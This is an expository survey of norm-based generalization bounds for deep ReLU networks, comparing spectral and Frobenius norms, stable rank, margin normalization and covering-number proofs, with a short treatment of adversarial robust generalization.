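# Spectral and Frobenius norms in generalization bounds for neural networks, with and without adversarial attacks

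## Networks, norms, margins and what a generalization bound says

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Useful bounds are hard to prove for neural networks, because the traditional approach of counting the adjustable weights doesn't work well. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the classical form, in which a model with p weights and n training examples has an error rate on new data that exceeds its training error rate by at most about √(p/n). For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images, that limit is about 4.5. Error rates never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, and theorists call such bounds vacuous. Yet networks of that size often generalize well, even though they can also memorize noise. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz,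 Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) describes experiments in which image classifiers reached zero training error on randomly assigned labels.

Theorists had long had a better measure for linear classifiers, based on the length of the weight vector and the distance of the training examples from the decision boundary. It applies even when the number of weights is infinite. Around 2017 several groups extended this idea to deep networks, measuring a network by the sizes of its weight matrices. Most of this work uses the spectral norm or the Frobenius norm, and much of the literature is an argument about which to use and whether to multiply or add the norms across layers. Later work addresses the same question for networks facing an adversary, who may change every input slightly in the most damaging direction.

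### The network, the gap and the margin

Most of the theory concerns the plainest kind of network. The input x is a list of d numbers whose Euclidean length is at most B. The network has L weight matrices, W_1 to W_L, and computes

f(x) = W_L φ( … φ(W_2 φ(W_1 x)) … )

where φ, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone. Each hidden layer has h units, the width. The output is a list of scores, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Attention layers, the building blocks of language models, do not fit this picture. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the result that standard attention has no finite limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input, and the arguments below need exactly such a limit.

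The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. For a classifier chosen before looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, keeps the gap below √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is about 0.7 percentage points. This bound does not apply directly to a trained network, because training selects the network for its performance on those same examples. The standard solution, as Nagarajan explains, is to prove a guarantee that covers every candidate network at once. This adds a term to the bound that grows with the capacity, or richness, of the set of candidates.

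Norm bounds also depend on how far a network scores the correct class above the others. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The margin loss at level γ is the fraction of examples whose margin is at most γ. It is at least as large as the ordinary error rate because it also counts correct predictions whose margin is at most γ as errors. Some proofs use a continuous version, the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ.

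Nearly every bound in this family has the same shape:

test error ≤ training margin loss at γ + constant × capacity / (γ√n) + a small term for an unlucky sample

A larger γ shrinks the capacity term but raises the margin loss, because fewer training examples have margins above γ. Quadrupling the amount of data halves the capacity term. Many papers write that term as the square root of squared capacity over γ²n, so a complexity measure may appear squared or unsquared, and it is easy to compare the two forms by mistake.

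### Spectral norm, Frobenius norm and stable rank

A matrix W maps the sphere of all vectors of length 1 to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The singular values of W are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The spectral norm, ‖W‖, is the largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any vector of length 1. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) states that it is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The two norms can therefore be compared through the singular values, since the Frobenius norm depends on all of them and the spectral norm only on the largest.

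The stable rank of a matrix W is ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖², the squared ratio of its Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and that, unlike the ordinary rank, it changes continuously with the matrix. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.01) has rank 2, but its stable rank is 1.0001 because it barely acts in the second direction. An h × h orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, so its stable rank is h.

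*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that the stable rank, despite its name, has none of the fundamental properties of rank. Deleting rows and columns can even raise it. For example, diag(10, 1, 1) has stable rank 1.02, but deleting its first row and column leaves diag(1, 1), which has stable rank 2. The stable rank measures how evenly a matrix stretches different directions, relative to the one it stretches most.

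### Why the norms of the layers multiply

Follow an input of length at most B through the network. The first matrix produces a vector of length at most ‖W_1‖B. The ReLU then sets some coordinates to zero and leaves the rest, so it cannot lengthen the vector. The second matrix stretches the result by at most ‖W_2‖, and so on to the last layer. The output therefore has length at most

B × ‖W_1‖ × ‖W_2‖ × … × ‖W_L‖.

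The same argument works for the difference between two inputs. Applying the ReLU to two numbers never increases the distance between them, and *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) shows that the same is true when it is applied to each coordinate of two vectors. If two inputs are a distance r apart, the distance between their outputs is at most r times the product of the spectral norms. The product is therefore an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input.

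The product of the layers' spectral norms is only an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, let W_1 = diag(1, 0) and W_2 = diag(0, 1). Each has spectral norm 1, so the product is 1. The first layer erases the second coordinate and the second layer erases the first, so the network outputs zero for every input and its Lipschitz constant is 0. A network reaches the product only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most, and the ReLU does not change that direction. Trained networks seldom come close to this. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the product as typically "overly pessimistic" in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants.

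Multiplying the matrices first and taking the spectral norm of the result is not a valid repair in general, although it gives the right answer, zero, in the example. Bartlett and colleagues warn against it because the norm of the product can be zero while the network computes a nonzero function. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units, where the first layer sends x to (x, −x) and the second adds the two hidden units. Without the ReLU, the sum is always zero. With it, the network computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|. The ReLU breaks the cancellation, so a safe argument has to account for every layer separately.

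### Why the margin goes underneath

Doubling every entry of the last matrix doubles every score and every margin but changes no prediction. It also doubles the product of spectral norms, so a capacity measure that used the product alone would rate the new network as twice as complex, although it makes the same mistakes. Shrinking the last matrix could likewise make this measure as small as one liked. Dividing the product by the margin γ removes the problem, since the two scale together.

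Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* why this matters in practice. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which falls towards zero only as the scores grow without limit. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further training keeps increasing the weights, so the raw norm mostly reflects how long training lasted. In their experiments, they use the fifth percentile of the margins over the training set instead of the smallest margin, which one odd example can distort. Bartlett and colleagues saw the norms grow in this way when they trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalization gap had levelled off, but the growth disappeared once they divided by the margin.

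The ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the margin γ is still not enough for a good bound. Neyshabur and colleagues report from earlier work that the capacity of the set of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most C scales as (C/γ)^d, where d is the input dimension. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072, so even a ratio of 2 gives 2^3072, which is far too large for a useful bound. Networks with given weight norms are a much smaller set than all functions with the same Lipschitz constant, and a usable bound has to exploit this. The bounds therefore include a second factor, which measures how much the weight matrices contain beyond their strongest direction. The main candidates for this factor are the Frobenius norm, the stable rank and the (2,1) norm, which is the sum of the lengths of a weight matrix's rows.

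### Moving scale around inside the network

Multiplying W_1 by 10 and dividing W_2 by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because the ReLU satisfies φ(10z) = 10φ(z) and the factors cancel. The product of spectral norms, the product of Frobenius norms, and each layer's ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm also stay the same, but the sum of squared weights can change enormously. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses this invariance in its proof to rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm, without loss of generality.

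The invariance holds only when whole layers are rescaled. Multiplying a single hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the function unchanged, but it can change the product of the norms. For example, if W_1 and W_2 are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the product of their spectral norms is 1 and the product of their squared Frobenius norms is 4. Rescaling the first hidden unit in this way gives W_1 = diag(10, 1) and W_2 = diag(0.1, 1). The spectral norms are then 10 and 1, so their product is 10, and the product of the squared Frobenius norms is about 102.

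This is a defect because a norm bound can change with the weights even when the function they compute does not. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show that the problem also affects PAC-Bayes bounds, which measure how far the trained weights are from a distribution fixed in advance. In a network with one hidden unit, rescaling the weights can make that distance arbitrarily large without changing the function. They then search for the most favourable rescaling. This typically reduced the distance term to about a quarter of its original size and the bound to about half, which brought some vacuous bounds below 1.

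### A two-layer example

Let W_1 = diag(2, 1, 1), and let W_2 have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The network has three inputs, three hidden units and two classes. Its scores are 2·max(x_1, 0) and max(x_2, 0), where x_1 and x_2 are the first two input coordinates.

| Layer | Singular values | Spectral norm | Squared Frobenius norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
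| W_2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The PAC-Bayes complexity Φ is the product of the squared spectral norms times the sum of the stable ranks. Here Φ = 4 × (1.5 + 2) = 14. The main alternative is the product of the squared Frobenius norms. Here it is 6 × 2 = 12. Which of the two is smaller depends on the matrices. If both layers had singular values 1, 1, 1, then Φ would be 1 × (3 + 3) = 6 and the Frobenius product would be 3 × 3 = 9.

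The Frobenius product equals the product of squared spectral norms times the product of the stable ranks, while Φ uses the sum of the stable ranks instead. With two layers, either the sum or the product can be larger, so neither measure is always smaller. With many layers of stable rank well above 1, the product of the stable ranks is much larger than their sum. Comparing the two measures does not settle which bound is tighter, because the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues multiplies Φ by L²h and a logarithm, and the Frobenius bounds have extra factors of their own.

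### Three ways to measure capacity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match noise. Each of the n training inputs gets a random sign, plus or minus, and the complexity is the expected agreement between these signs and the values of the best-matching function in the class, averaged over the inputs. Jakubovitz and colleagues derive it for linear functions w·x, with weight vectors of length at most a and inputs of length at most B. The best w points along the signed sum of the inputs. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms in the squared length of that sum cancel on average, so the sum has typical length at most B√n and the complexity is at most aB/√n. The ramp loss has slope 1/γ, where γ is the margin, and this adds a factor of 1/γ. The resulting capacity term is 2aB/(γ√n), which does not depend on the number of weights.

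A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in a class to a given accuracy. This replaces an infinite class with a finite list, and the logarithm of the covering number serves as the measure of capacity. Dudley's entropy integral, a classical result, converts covering numbers at all accuracies into an upper bound on Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and colleagues cover a network one layer at a time. An approximation error in an early layer passes through all the later layers, each of which can magnify it by up to its spectral norm, so their bound contains the product of the spectral norms.

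PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks with random noise added to their learned weights. They require a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The noisy network's average error on new data exceeds its average error on the training data by at most roughly √(KL/n), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the noisy weights' distribution is from the prior. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian with variance σ², and the prior is centred at zero, KL is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms divided by 2σ². More noise therefore gives a better bound, until the noise spoils the predictions. Neyshabur and colleagues extend the guarantee to the noiseless network, provided that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4. The amount of noise this allows depends on the layers' spectral norms,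 which limit how much the noise can change the scores.

### The worst case within a radius

Generalization bounds for adversarial attacks use the worst-case loss. For an input x with correct label y and an attack radius ε, this is the largest loss, measured against y, at any x′ within distance ε of x. The robust generalization gap is the average worst-case loss on new data minus the average on the training data. When ε = 0, it equals the ordinary generalization gap.

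Margins and Lipschitz constants also certify robustness. Brau and colleagues state that a prediction cannot change if the input moves a Euclidean distance less than the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. The √2 is needed because the difference between two scores can change faster than the score vector as a whole. In the two-layer example, the input (1, 0.5, 0) gets scores 2 and 0.5, so its margin is 1.5 if the first class is correct. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so the certified radius is 1.5/(2√2), or about 0.53. The nearest input that ties the two scores is (0.4, 0.8, 0), at distance 0.67. The certificate is therefore valid but somewhat conservative, even though the product of spectral norms equals the Lipschitz constant for this network. It applies whether or not the prediction is correct.

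For most networks, nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly, because deciding whether a ReLU network's prediction stays the same under every input change within a given radius is NP-complete. Researchers instead run an attack algorithm and use the worst input it finds, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the network on such inputs, so it also underestimates that loss. Attacks also complicate proofs that work through the network one layer at a time, because the most damaging x′ depends on the weights and the maximum is taken over the loss of the whole network.

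## Bounds that multiply the Frobenius norms of the layers

The Frobenius norm is the length of a weight matrix written out as one long vector, so the most direct way to carry the bound for linear classifiers over to deep networks is to multiply the Frobenius norms of the layers. Write M for this product, ‖W_1‖_F × … × ‖W_L‖_F. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with one output score and product at most M have a Rademacher complexity of order

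B × 2^L × M / √n.

The width h does not appear, so the bound holds even for infinitely wide layers. The 2015 paper treats a family of norms, which take the p-norm of each unit's incoming weights and then the q-norm of the results across units. The width drops out exactly when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1, and the Frobenius norm, with p = q = 2, satisfies this with equality. When 1/p + 1/q < 1, a network with three or more layers and enough hidden units can fit any labels on any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm.

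The product M is also related to weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights during training. Among the rescalings of whole layers that leave the function unchanged, the sum of squared weights is smallest when all layers have the same Frobenius norm, and it then equals L × M^(2/L). For ReLU networks, limiting the sum of squared weights is therefore equivalent to limiting M.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

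The proof removes layers from the top until only a linear function remains. Let s_1, …, s_n be the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity. The network is u·φ(V g(x)), where u is the last weight matrix (a single row, since there is one output), V is the weight matrix before it, and g(x) is the output of the layers below V.

The signed sum of the outputs is u·Σ s_i φ(V g(x_i)). As with a linear classifier, the u of a given norm that maximizes this sum points along the vector Σ s_i φ(V g(x_i)), so the maximum equals ‖u‖ times the length of that vector. The last layer therefore contributes only the factor ‖u‖.

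The matrix V comes next, and here the proof uses the homogeneity of the ReLU. Each row v_j of V is its length ‖v_j‖ times a unit vector e_j, and the ReLU lets the length pass through: φ(v_j·g) = ‖v_j‖ φ(e_j·g). The squared length of the vector is then

Σ_j ‖v_j‖² A(e_j)², where A(e) = |Σ_i s_i φ(e·g(x_i))|.

The squared row lengths add up to ‖V‖_F², so the Frobenius norm fixes their total. The match with the random signs is largest when the row with the largest A gets the whole total and the other rows are zero. A whole matrix therefore matches the random signs no better than one neuron whose incoming weights have length ‖V‖_F, which removes the width from the bound. This step would fail with a limit on the spectral norm, because all h rows of an orthogonal matrix have length 1, which is also its spectral norm.

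One neuron with a ReLU remains. The contraction lemma, a standard result, removes the ReLU and multiplies the bound by 2. This leaves a linear unit on top of the lower layers, which is a network with L − 1 layers, so the same argument applies again. After L − 1 rounds, the bound includes a factor of 2^(L−1) and the product M. These multiply the remaining linear quantity, which Jakubovitz and colleagues bound by B/√n.

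The recursion needs the same n inputs at every round. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that this condition does not hold under an attack.

The factor of 2 comes from the absolute value in A. A set of linear functions contains the negative of each of its members, so the absolute value makes no difference for them. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so its negative is not another ReLU neuron, and the proof must handle the two signs separately. Antisymmetric activations, for which φ(−z) = −φ(z), avoid this problem, and Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound for them without the exponential factor. That bound limits the sum of absolute weights into each unit instead of the Frobenius norm. For the ReLU, they gave a set of functions on three inputs for which mixing the functions and applying the ReLU strictly raises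 the complexity. An induction that tracks only the Rademacher complexity from layer to layer therefore cannot avoid exponential growth.

Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) write this capacity in squared form, as the product of 4‖W_i‖_F² over the layers, divided by the squared margin γ². For ten layers, the factors of 4 alone multiply the amount of data needed by about a million.

### Moving the factor of 2 inside a logarithm

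Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, argue that a satisfactory bound should not grow with depth when the norms are controlled. Their example is a ReLU network whose first layer is a single neuron and whose later layers are positive numbers. However deep it is, this network computes the same function as one ReLU neuron with weights of length M, so its complexity is of order BM/√n.

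Their improvement keeps the peeling argument but applies it to a different quantity. Let S be the best agreement any network in the class achieves with the signs, that is, the largest value of Σ s_i f(x_i). The Rademacher complexity is the average of S divided by n. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

average of S ≤ (1/λ) × ln(average of e^(λS)).

The exponential is convex and increasing, and the reduction from a matrix to one neuron still works inside any such function. Each round still doubles the average, but now the doubling happens inside the logarithm. After all the layers are gone, the right-hand side is

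(1/λ) × ln(2^L × average of e^(λZ)), where Z = M × ‖Σ s_i x_i‖.

The factor 2^L has become the term L ln 2 / λ. The average of Z is at most MB√n. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2MB, so Z stays close to its average, and its fluctuations add at most λM²B²n/2. A large λ shrinks the depth term and a small λ shrinks the fluctuation term. The best compromise is λ = √(2 ln 2 · L)/(MB√n), and it gives

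Rademacher complexity ≤ BM (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) / √n.

The square root can also be explained by treating the doublings as a choice among 2^L random quantities, each fluctuating by about σ. The largest of N such quantities typically exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N), which is σ√(2L ln 2) when N = 2^L.

| Layers L | Factor from 2015 proof, 2^(L−1) | Factor from logarithm, √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 |
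|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 9.3 |

The theorem covers a class of networks whose norm limits are fixed in advance, but ordinary training sets no such limits. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem to the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and split the allowed failure probability among them. The trained network then falls into one of these classes, which increases the norm in the bound by at most a factor of 2 and adds a small term.

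### When the depth factor disappears

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound with no depth factor, under stronger conditions. Let P be the product of the layers' spectral norms. The ratio M/P is the product of the square roots of the stable ranks, so it is at least 1. If M/P stays below some constant regardless of depth, then at least one of the first k layers has a ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm of at most (M/P)^(1/k). For M/P = 2 and k = 50, that layer's stable rank is at most 1.03, so its matrix is almost rank one.

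Replacing that layer with the rank-one matrix formed from its largest singular value and the matching singular vectors changes the output by at most BP√(4 ln(M/P)/k). A rank-one layer passes on a single number, so everything above it is a function of one variable with a limited Lipschitz constant. Such functions add little complexity, so the network can be bounded as if it had at most k layers. A larger k makes the replacement more accurate but leaves a deeper network to bound. The best k gives a capacity term that shrinks as n^(−1/4), up to logarithms.

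This rate is slow, since halving the term takes 16 times the data instead of 4. Ignoring logarithms, the depth-free version is smaller than the √L version only when L exceeds √n, which is about 224 layers for 50,000 examples. Both M and M/P also have to stay bounded as the network gets deeper, so nearly every layer has to be close to rank one. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive in practice, because a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer makes M equal to 2^L.

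Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removes most of the depth factor in the opposite case, where the layers are far from rank one, and keeps the 1/√n rate. The proof peels the layers in blocks. Between blocks, it uses the fact that outputs never exceed B times the product of the spectral norms so far, which limits how much the best agreement with the signs can fluctuate. This limit is tighter than the one from the Frobenius norms. The resulting bound is

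15 BM √(1 + R_1 + … + R_(L−1)) / √n,

where R_k is the product, over the first k layers, of the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm. If every layer has stable rank 4, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which stays below 2 at any depth. If every layer has rank one, each R_k is 1 and the √L returns. The constant of 15 is not small, though. With stable rank 4, Sellke's factor is about 21, and the formula of Golowich and colleagues gives a smaller number for any network with fewer than 295 layers.

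### Why spectral norms alone are not enough

All these bounds contain M, which can be far larger than P, so a bound with P alone would be better. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the dependence on P is unavoidable. For ReLU networks whose spectral norms have product at most P, the complexity is at least a constant times BP/√n when every input has length B. Their argument reduces to the linear case and does not rule out a matching upper bound.

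Golowich and colleagues rule one out for the Rademacher complexity. For any depth, width h and limits on the spectral norms with product P, there are a loss with Lipschitz constant 1/γ and a set of n inputs for which the complexity is at least a constant times

BP √h / (γ√n).

A bound that uses only the spectral norms must include a factor of at least √h, so it requires at least h times as much data for the same guarantee. The proof uses the h coordinate directions as inputs, each scaled to length B and repeated n/h times. The first layer is a diagonal matrix, the next step takes the largest coordinate, and the remaining layers only multiply by constants. With a spectral norm of 1, each diagonal entry can be 1 or −1 independently, so the network can respond to each group of repeated inputs separately. The random signs in the Rademacher complexity add up to about √(n/h) in absolute value for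 each group. The h groups therefore give √(hn), or √(h/n) after division by n. With a Frobenius norm of 1, diagonal entries of equal size could be no larger than 1/√h, which removes the extra √h.

This result has two gaps. Taking the largest coordinate is not a ReLU, and a large Rademacher complexity does not prove that learning needs many examples. The complexity grows with the size of the outputs, while a bounded loss such as the error rate does not. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed both gaps. A class of networks shatters a set of points with margin γ if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some network in the class puts the 1s at least γ above a common threshold and the 0s at least γ below it. The size of the largest such set is a lower limit on the number of examples a learner needs. For ordinary ReLU networks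 with one hidden layer, Vardi and colleagues proved that this size is at least a constant times

(BP/γ)² × h,

provided that the input dimension is large enough and BP/γ is not too small.

The factor of h comes from the ReLU, since without it the network would be a linear function with weights of length at most P, regardless of h. For example, an h × h matrix whose entries are 1/√h with random signs has a spectral norm below a constant that doesn't depend on h, because its rows point in very different directions. Two ReLUs can replace each entry with its absolute value, since |z| = φ(z) + φ(−z). Every entry is then 1/√h, so the rows are identical and the spectral norm is √h. The Frobenius norm is √h for both matrices, because it doesn't depend on the signs of the entries.

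This example explains why bounds with a product of spectral norms also include a second norm. The random-sign matrix and a rank-one matrix can have the same spectral norm, yet the first gives a much richer network, so a width-free bound needs a quantity that distinguishes them. One such quantity is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which is 1 for the rank-one matrix and proportional to h for the random-sign matrix. The stable rank is at most h, and this worst case is the factor of h in the lower bound. Vardi and colleagues proved that limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer is sufficient for a width-free bound. The number of examples is then of order (B × the product of the two norms / γ)², up to logarithms, for any Lipschitz activation that is zero at zero.

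A limit on the spectral norm alone is enough for networks with one hidden layer if the activation is smooth enough, and for certain convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. For deep networks, Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, proved a bound that depends on the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, with no dependence on depth or width. However, the bound requires exponentially many examples. In their basic case, a matrix with Frobenius norm at most a followed by a fixed Lipschitz function, about 2 to the power (a/t)² examples are enough to reach accuracy t, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. They also show that some Lipschitz functions require this many.

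### The cost of the product

Suppose every layer has spectral norm 1 and stable rank r. Its squared Frobenius norm is then r, and the squared product M² is

r × r × … × r = r^L.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that this exponential growth is a hidden drawback of a bound that otherwise hardly depends explicitly on the size of the network. For r = 4, M equals 2^L, which reintroduces the factor that Golowich and colleagues removed. The capacity term in the bound of Golowich and colleagues drops below 1 only when the number of examples exceeds roughly L × r^L × (B/γ)². With ten layers and a margin as large as the inputs (γ = B), which is close to the best possible when the spectral norms are 1, this takes about 10,000 examples for r = 2. For r = 10, which is a small stable rank for a layer with hundreds of units, it takes about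 10^11.

Sharper peeling cannot remove this growth, because the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues also covers Frobenius norms. The class of networks restricted only in their Frobenius norms has a complexity of at least a constant times BM/(γ√n). The proof uses networks with a single unit per layer, so each layer's spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm and the outputs can be as large as BM. A network with unit spectral norms never produces an output longer than B, but the Frobenius bound is the same for it as for networks whose outputs are r^(L/2) times larger, which multiplies the data requirement by r^L. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this factor by keeping the spectral norms in the product and using the second norm only in a sum over layers, which their covering-number proof makes possible.

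## The covering-number bound with a product of spectral norms

Let P again be the product of the layers' spectral norms. For each layer, let a_i be the (2,1) norm of W_i (the sum of its row lengths) divided by its spectral norm. The covering complexity of Bartlett and colleagues is

R = P × (a_1^(2/3) + … + a_L^(2/3))^(3/2).

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

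test error ≤ training margin loss at γ + O( B R ln h / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where the O hides a constant and some further logarithms, and h is the largest dimension of any weight matrix, including the input dimension d. Because the statement holds for all margins at once, one can choose γ after training.

In the two-layer example with W_1 = diag(2, 1, 1), the rows of W_1 have lengths 2, 1 and 1, so its (2,1) norm is 4 and a_1 = 4/2 = 2. The two rows of W_2 have length 1 and its spectral norm is 1, so a_2 = 2. With P = 2, this gives R = 2 × (2 × 2^(2/3))^(3/2), or about 11.3. The product of the Frobenius norms is only about 3.5, so the older measure is better for a network this small.

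The advantage of R appears with depth, because the second norm enters through a sum, but R still depends on depth. Golowich and colleagues note that every a_i is at least 1, so R is at least P × L^(3/2). Even if BP/γ stays constant, the bound becomes trivial once L reaches the order of n^(1/3), which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples. Their rank-one replacement gives a depth-free version of this bound too, if the a_i and the products of norms stay bounded. With a limit on the Frobenius norms, the capacity term then shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

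The theorem also covers more kinds of network than the peeling proofs, which rely on special properties of the ReLU. It requires only that each activation map zero to zero and have a known Lipschitz constant. These constants multiply P. Max-pooling, which replaces each block of values by its largest member, meets these conditions. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 if the blocks do not overlap, and at most √m if each value belongs to at most m blocks.

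### Reference matrices

In its full form, the theorem replaces the (2,1) norm of W_i with the (2,1) norm of W_i − M_i, where the reference matrix M_i can be any matrix that does not depend on the training data. Setting M_i = 0 gives the formula above, and Bartlett and colleagues consider this good enough for AlexNet. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, they suggest the identity matrix.

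The choice of reference matrix can change a_i greatly. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has 1,000 rows of length 1 and spectral norm 1, so a_i = 1,000. If training changes each row by a vector of length 0.01, measuring from the identity reduces a_i to about 10. The initial weights are another natural reference, and they make the bound depend on how far training moved the weights. Changing the reference matrix does not reduce P, which still contains the spectral norm of W_i itself.

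### Covering the outputs of one layer

The proof builds a finite list of networks such that every network in the class has outputs on the training inputs close to those of some network in the list. It starts with a single layer with weight matrix W. Let Z be the matrix whose n columns are the layer's input vectors, one per training example, and let b be an upper bound on the (2,1) norm of W. The aim is to approximate every possible output WZ to within Frobenius distance η.

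The product WZ is a sum with one term per weight. The term for W_jk has W_jk z_k in row j and zeros elsewhere, where z_k is the kth row of Z, so its size is |W_jk| × ‖z_k‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sizes of the terms from row j of W add up to at most the Euclidean length of that row times ‖Z‖_F. The row lengths add up to at most b, so the sizes of all the terms add up to at most b‖Z‖_F. The (2,1) norm appears in the bound because it is the sum of these row lengths.

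We pick a term at random, with probability proportional to its size, and rescale it to size b‖Z‖_F. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, we can split the rest equally between two opposite terms, which cancel in expectation. The expected value of a pick is then WZ. The average of k independent picks has an expected squared distance from WZ of at most b²‖Z‖_F²/k, so at least one outcome satisfies this bound. Some average of k single-weight terms therefore lies within η of WZ once k is at least (b‖Z‖_F/η)². This argument is known as Maurey's sparsification lemma.

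There are at most 2h² rescaled terms to pick from, one for each weight and sign, and therefore at most (2h²)^k averages. Up to rounding k to a whole number, this gives

ln(size of the list) ≤ (b‖Z‖_F/η)² × ln(2h²).

The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm.

With a limit on the Frobenius norm, this formula would need an extra factor of h, and a better proof could not remove it in general. Suppose Z is the identity matrix and W can be any h × h matrix with Frobenius norm at most a. These matrices form a ball in h² dimensions, and comparing volumes shows that a list with accuracy a/2 needs at least 2^(h²) members. For h = 1,000, the logarithm of that number is about 690,000, while the formula with b = a and no extra factor gives only about 58,000.

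### Passing the error through the later layers

For every approximate output of the first layer, the proof applies the ReLU and builds a new list of approximate outputs for the second layer, repeating this through the last layer. The sizes of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. Older covering proofs covered the weights, unit by unit, and their bounds contained the number of weights as a factor. The lists in this proof only have to approximate the outputs on the n training inputs.

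Suppose layer i adds an error of η_i. Each later layer magnifies this error by at most its spectral norm, so the total error at the output is at most

η_1‖W_2‖…‖W_L‖ + η_2‖W_3‖…‖W_L‖ + … + η_L.

The spectral norms also limit the input to layer i, whose Frobenius norm is at most B√n × ‖W_1‖…‖W_(i−1)‖. The list therefore depends on the layers before i through the size of this input and on the layers after i through the accuracy the list needs.

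### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Let t be the total error allowed at the output, and give layer i a share α_i of it, with the shares adding up to 1. Then η_i = α_i t / (‖W_(i+1)‖…‖W_L‖). Substituting this into the formula for one layer gives a log list size of

B²n P² ln(2h²) / t² × a_i²/α_i².

The spectral norms of the layers before and after layer i multiply to P/‖W_i‖, and dividing the (2,1) norm by ‖W_i‖ gives the ratio a_i. The best shares α_i of the allowed error, which sum to 1, minimize the sum of a_i²/α_i² over the layers. At the minimum, moving a little of the allowed error from one layer to another doesn't reduce this sum, so the derivative −2a_i²/α_i³ is the same for every layer and α_i is proportional to a_i^(2/3). If S is the sum of the a_i^(2/3), then α_i = a_i^(2/3)/S and the minimum is S³. The capacity term depends on the square root of the log list size, so it contains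 the factor S^(3/2).

For example, suppose there are two layers with a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 8. The best shares are 1/5 and 4/5, which give a sum of 25 + 100 = 125, while equal shares give 4 + 256 = 260. If all L layers have the same ratio a, the best shares are equal and the sum is L³a². One factor of L comes from adding up the layers, and the other two come from giving each layer only 1/L of the allowed error.

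### From list sizes to an error rate

The log covering number has the form (C/t)², where C does not depend on the accuracy t. Dudley's bound integrates its square root, C/t, over t. The integral of 1/t is a logarithm, so this gives C times a factor of order ln n.

The list has to cover the losses as well as the scores. Changing the scores by some distance changes the margin by at most twice that distance, however many classes there are, and the ramp loss multiplies this by at most 1/γ. The bound therefore does not explicitly depend on the number of classes. Earlier analyses handled each score separately and had a factor of √k for k classes.

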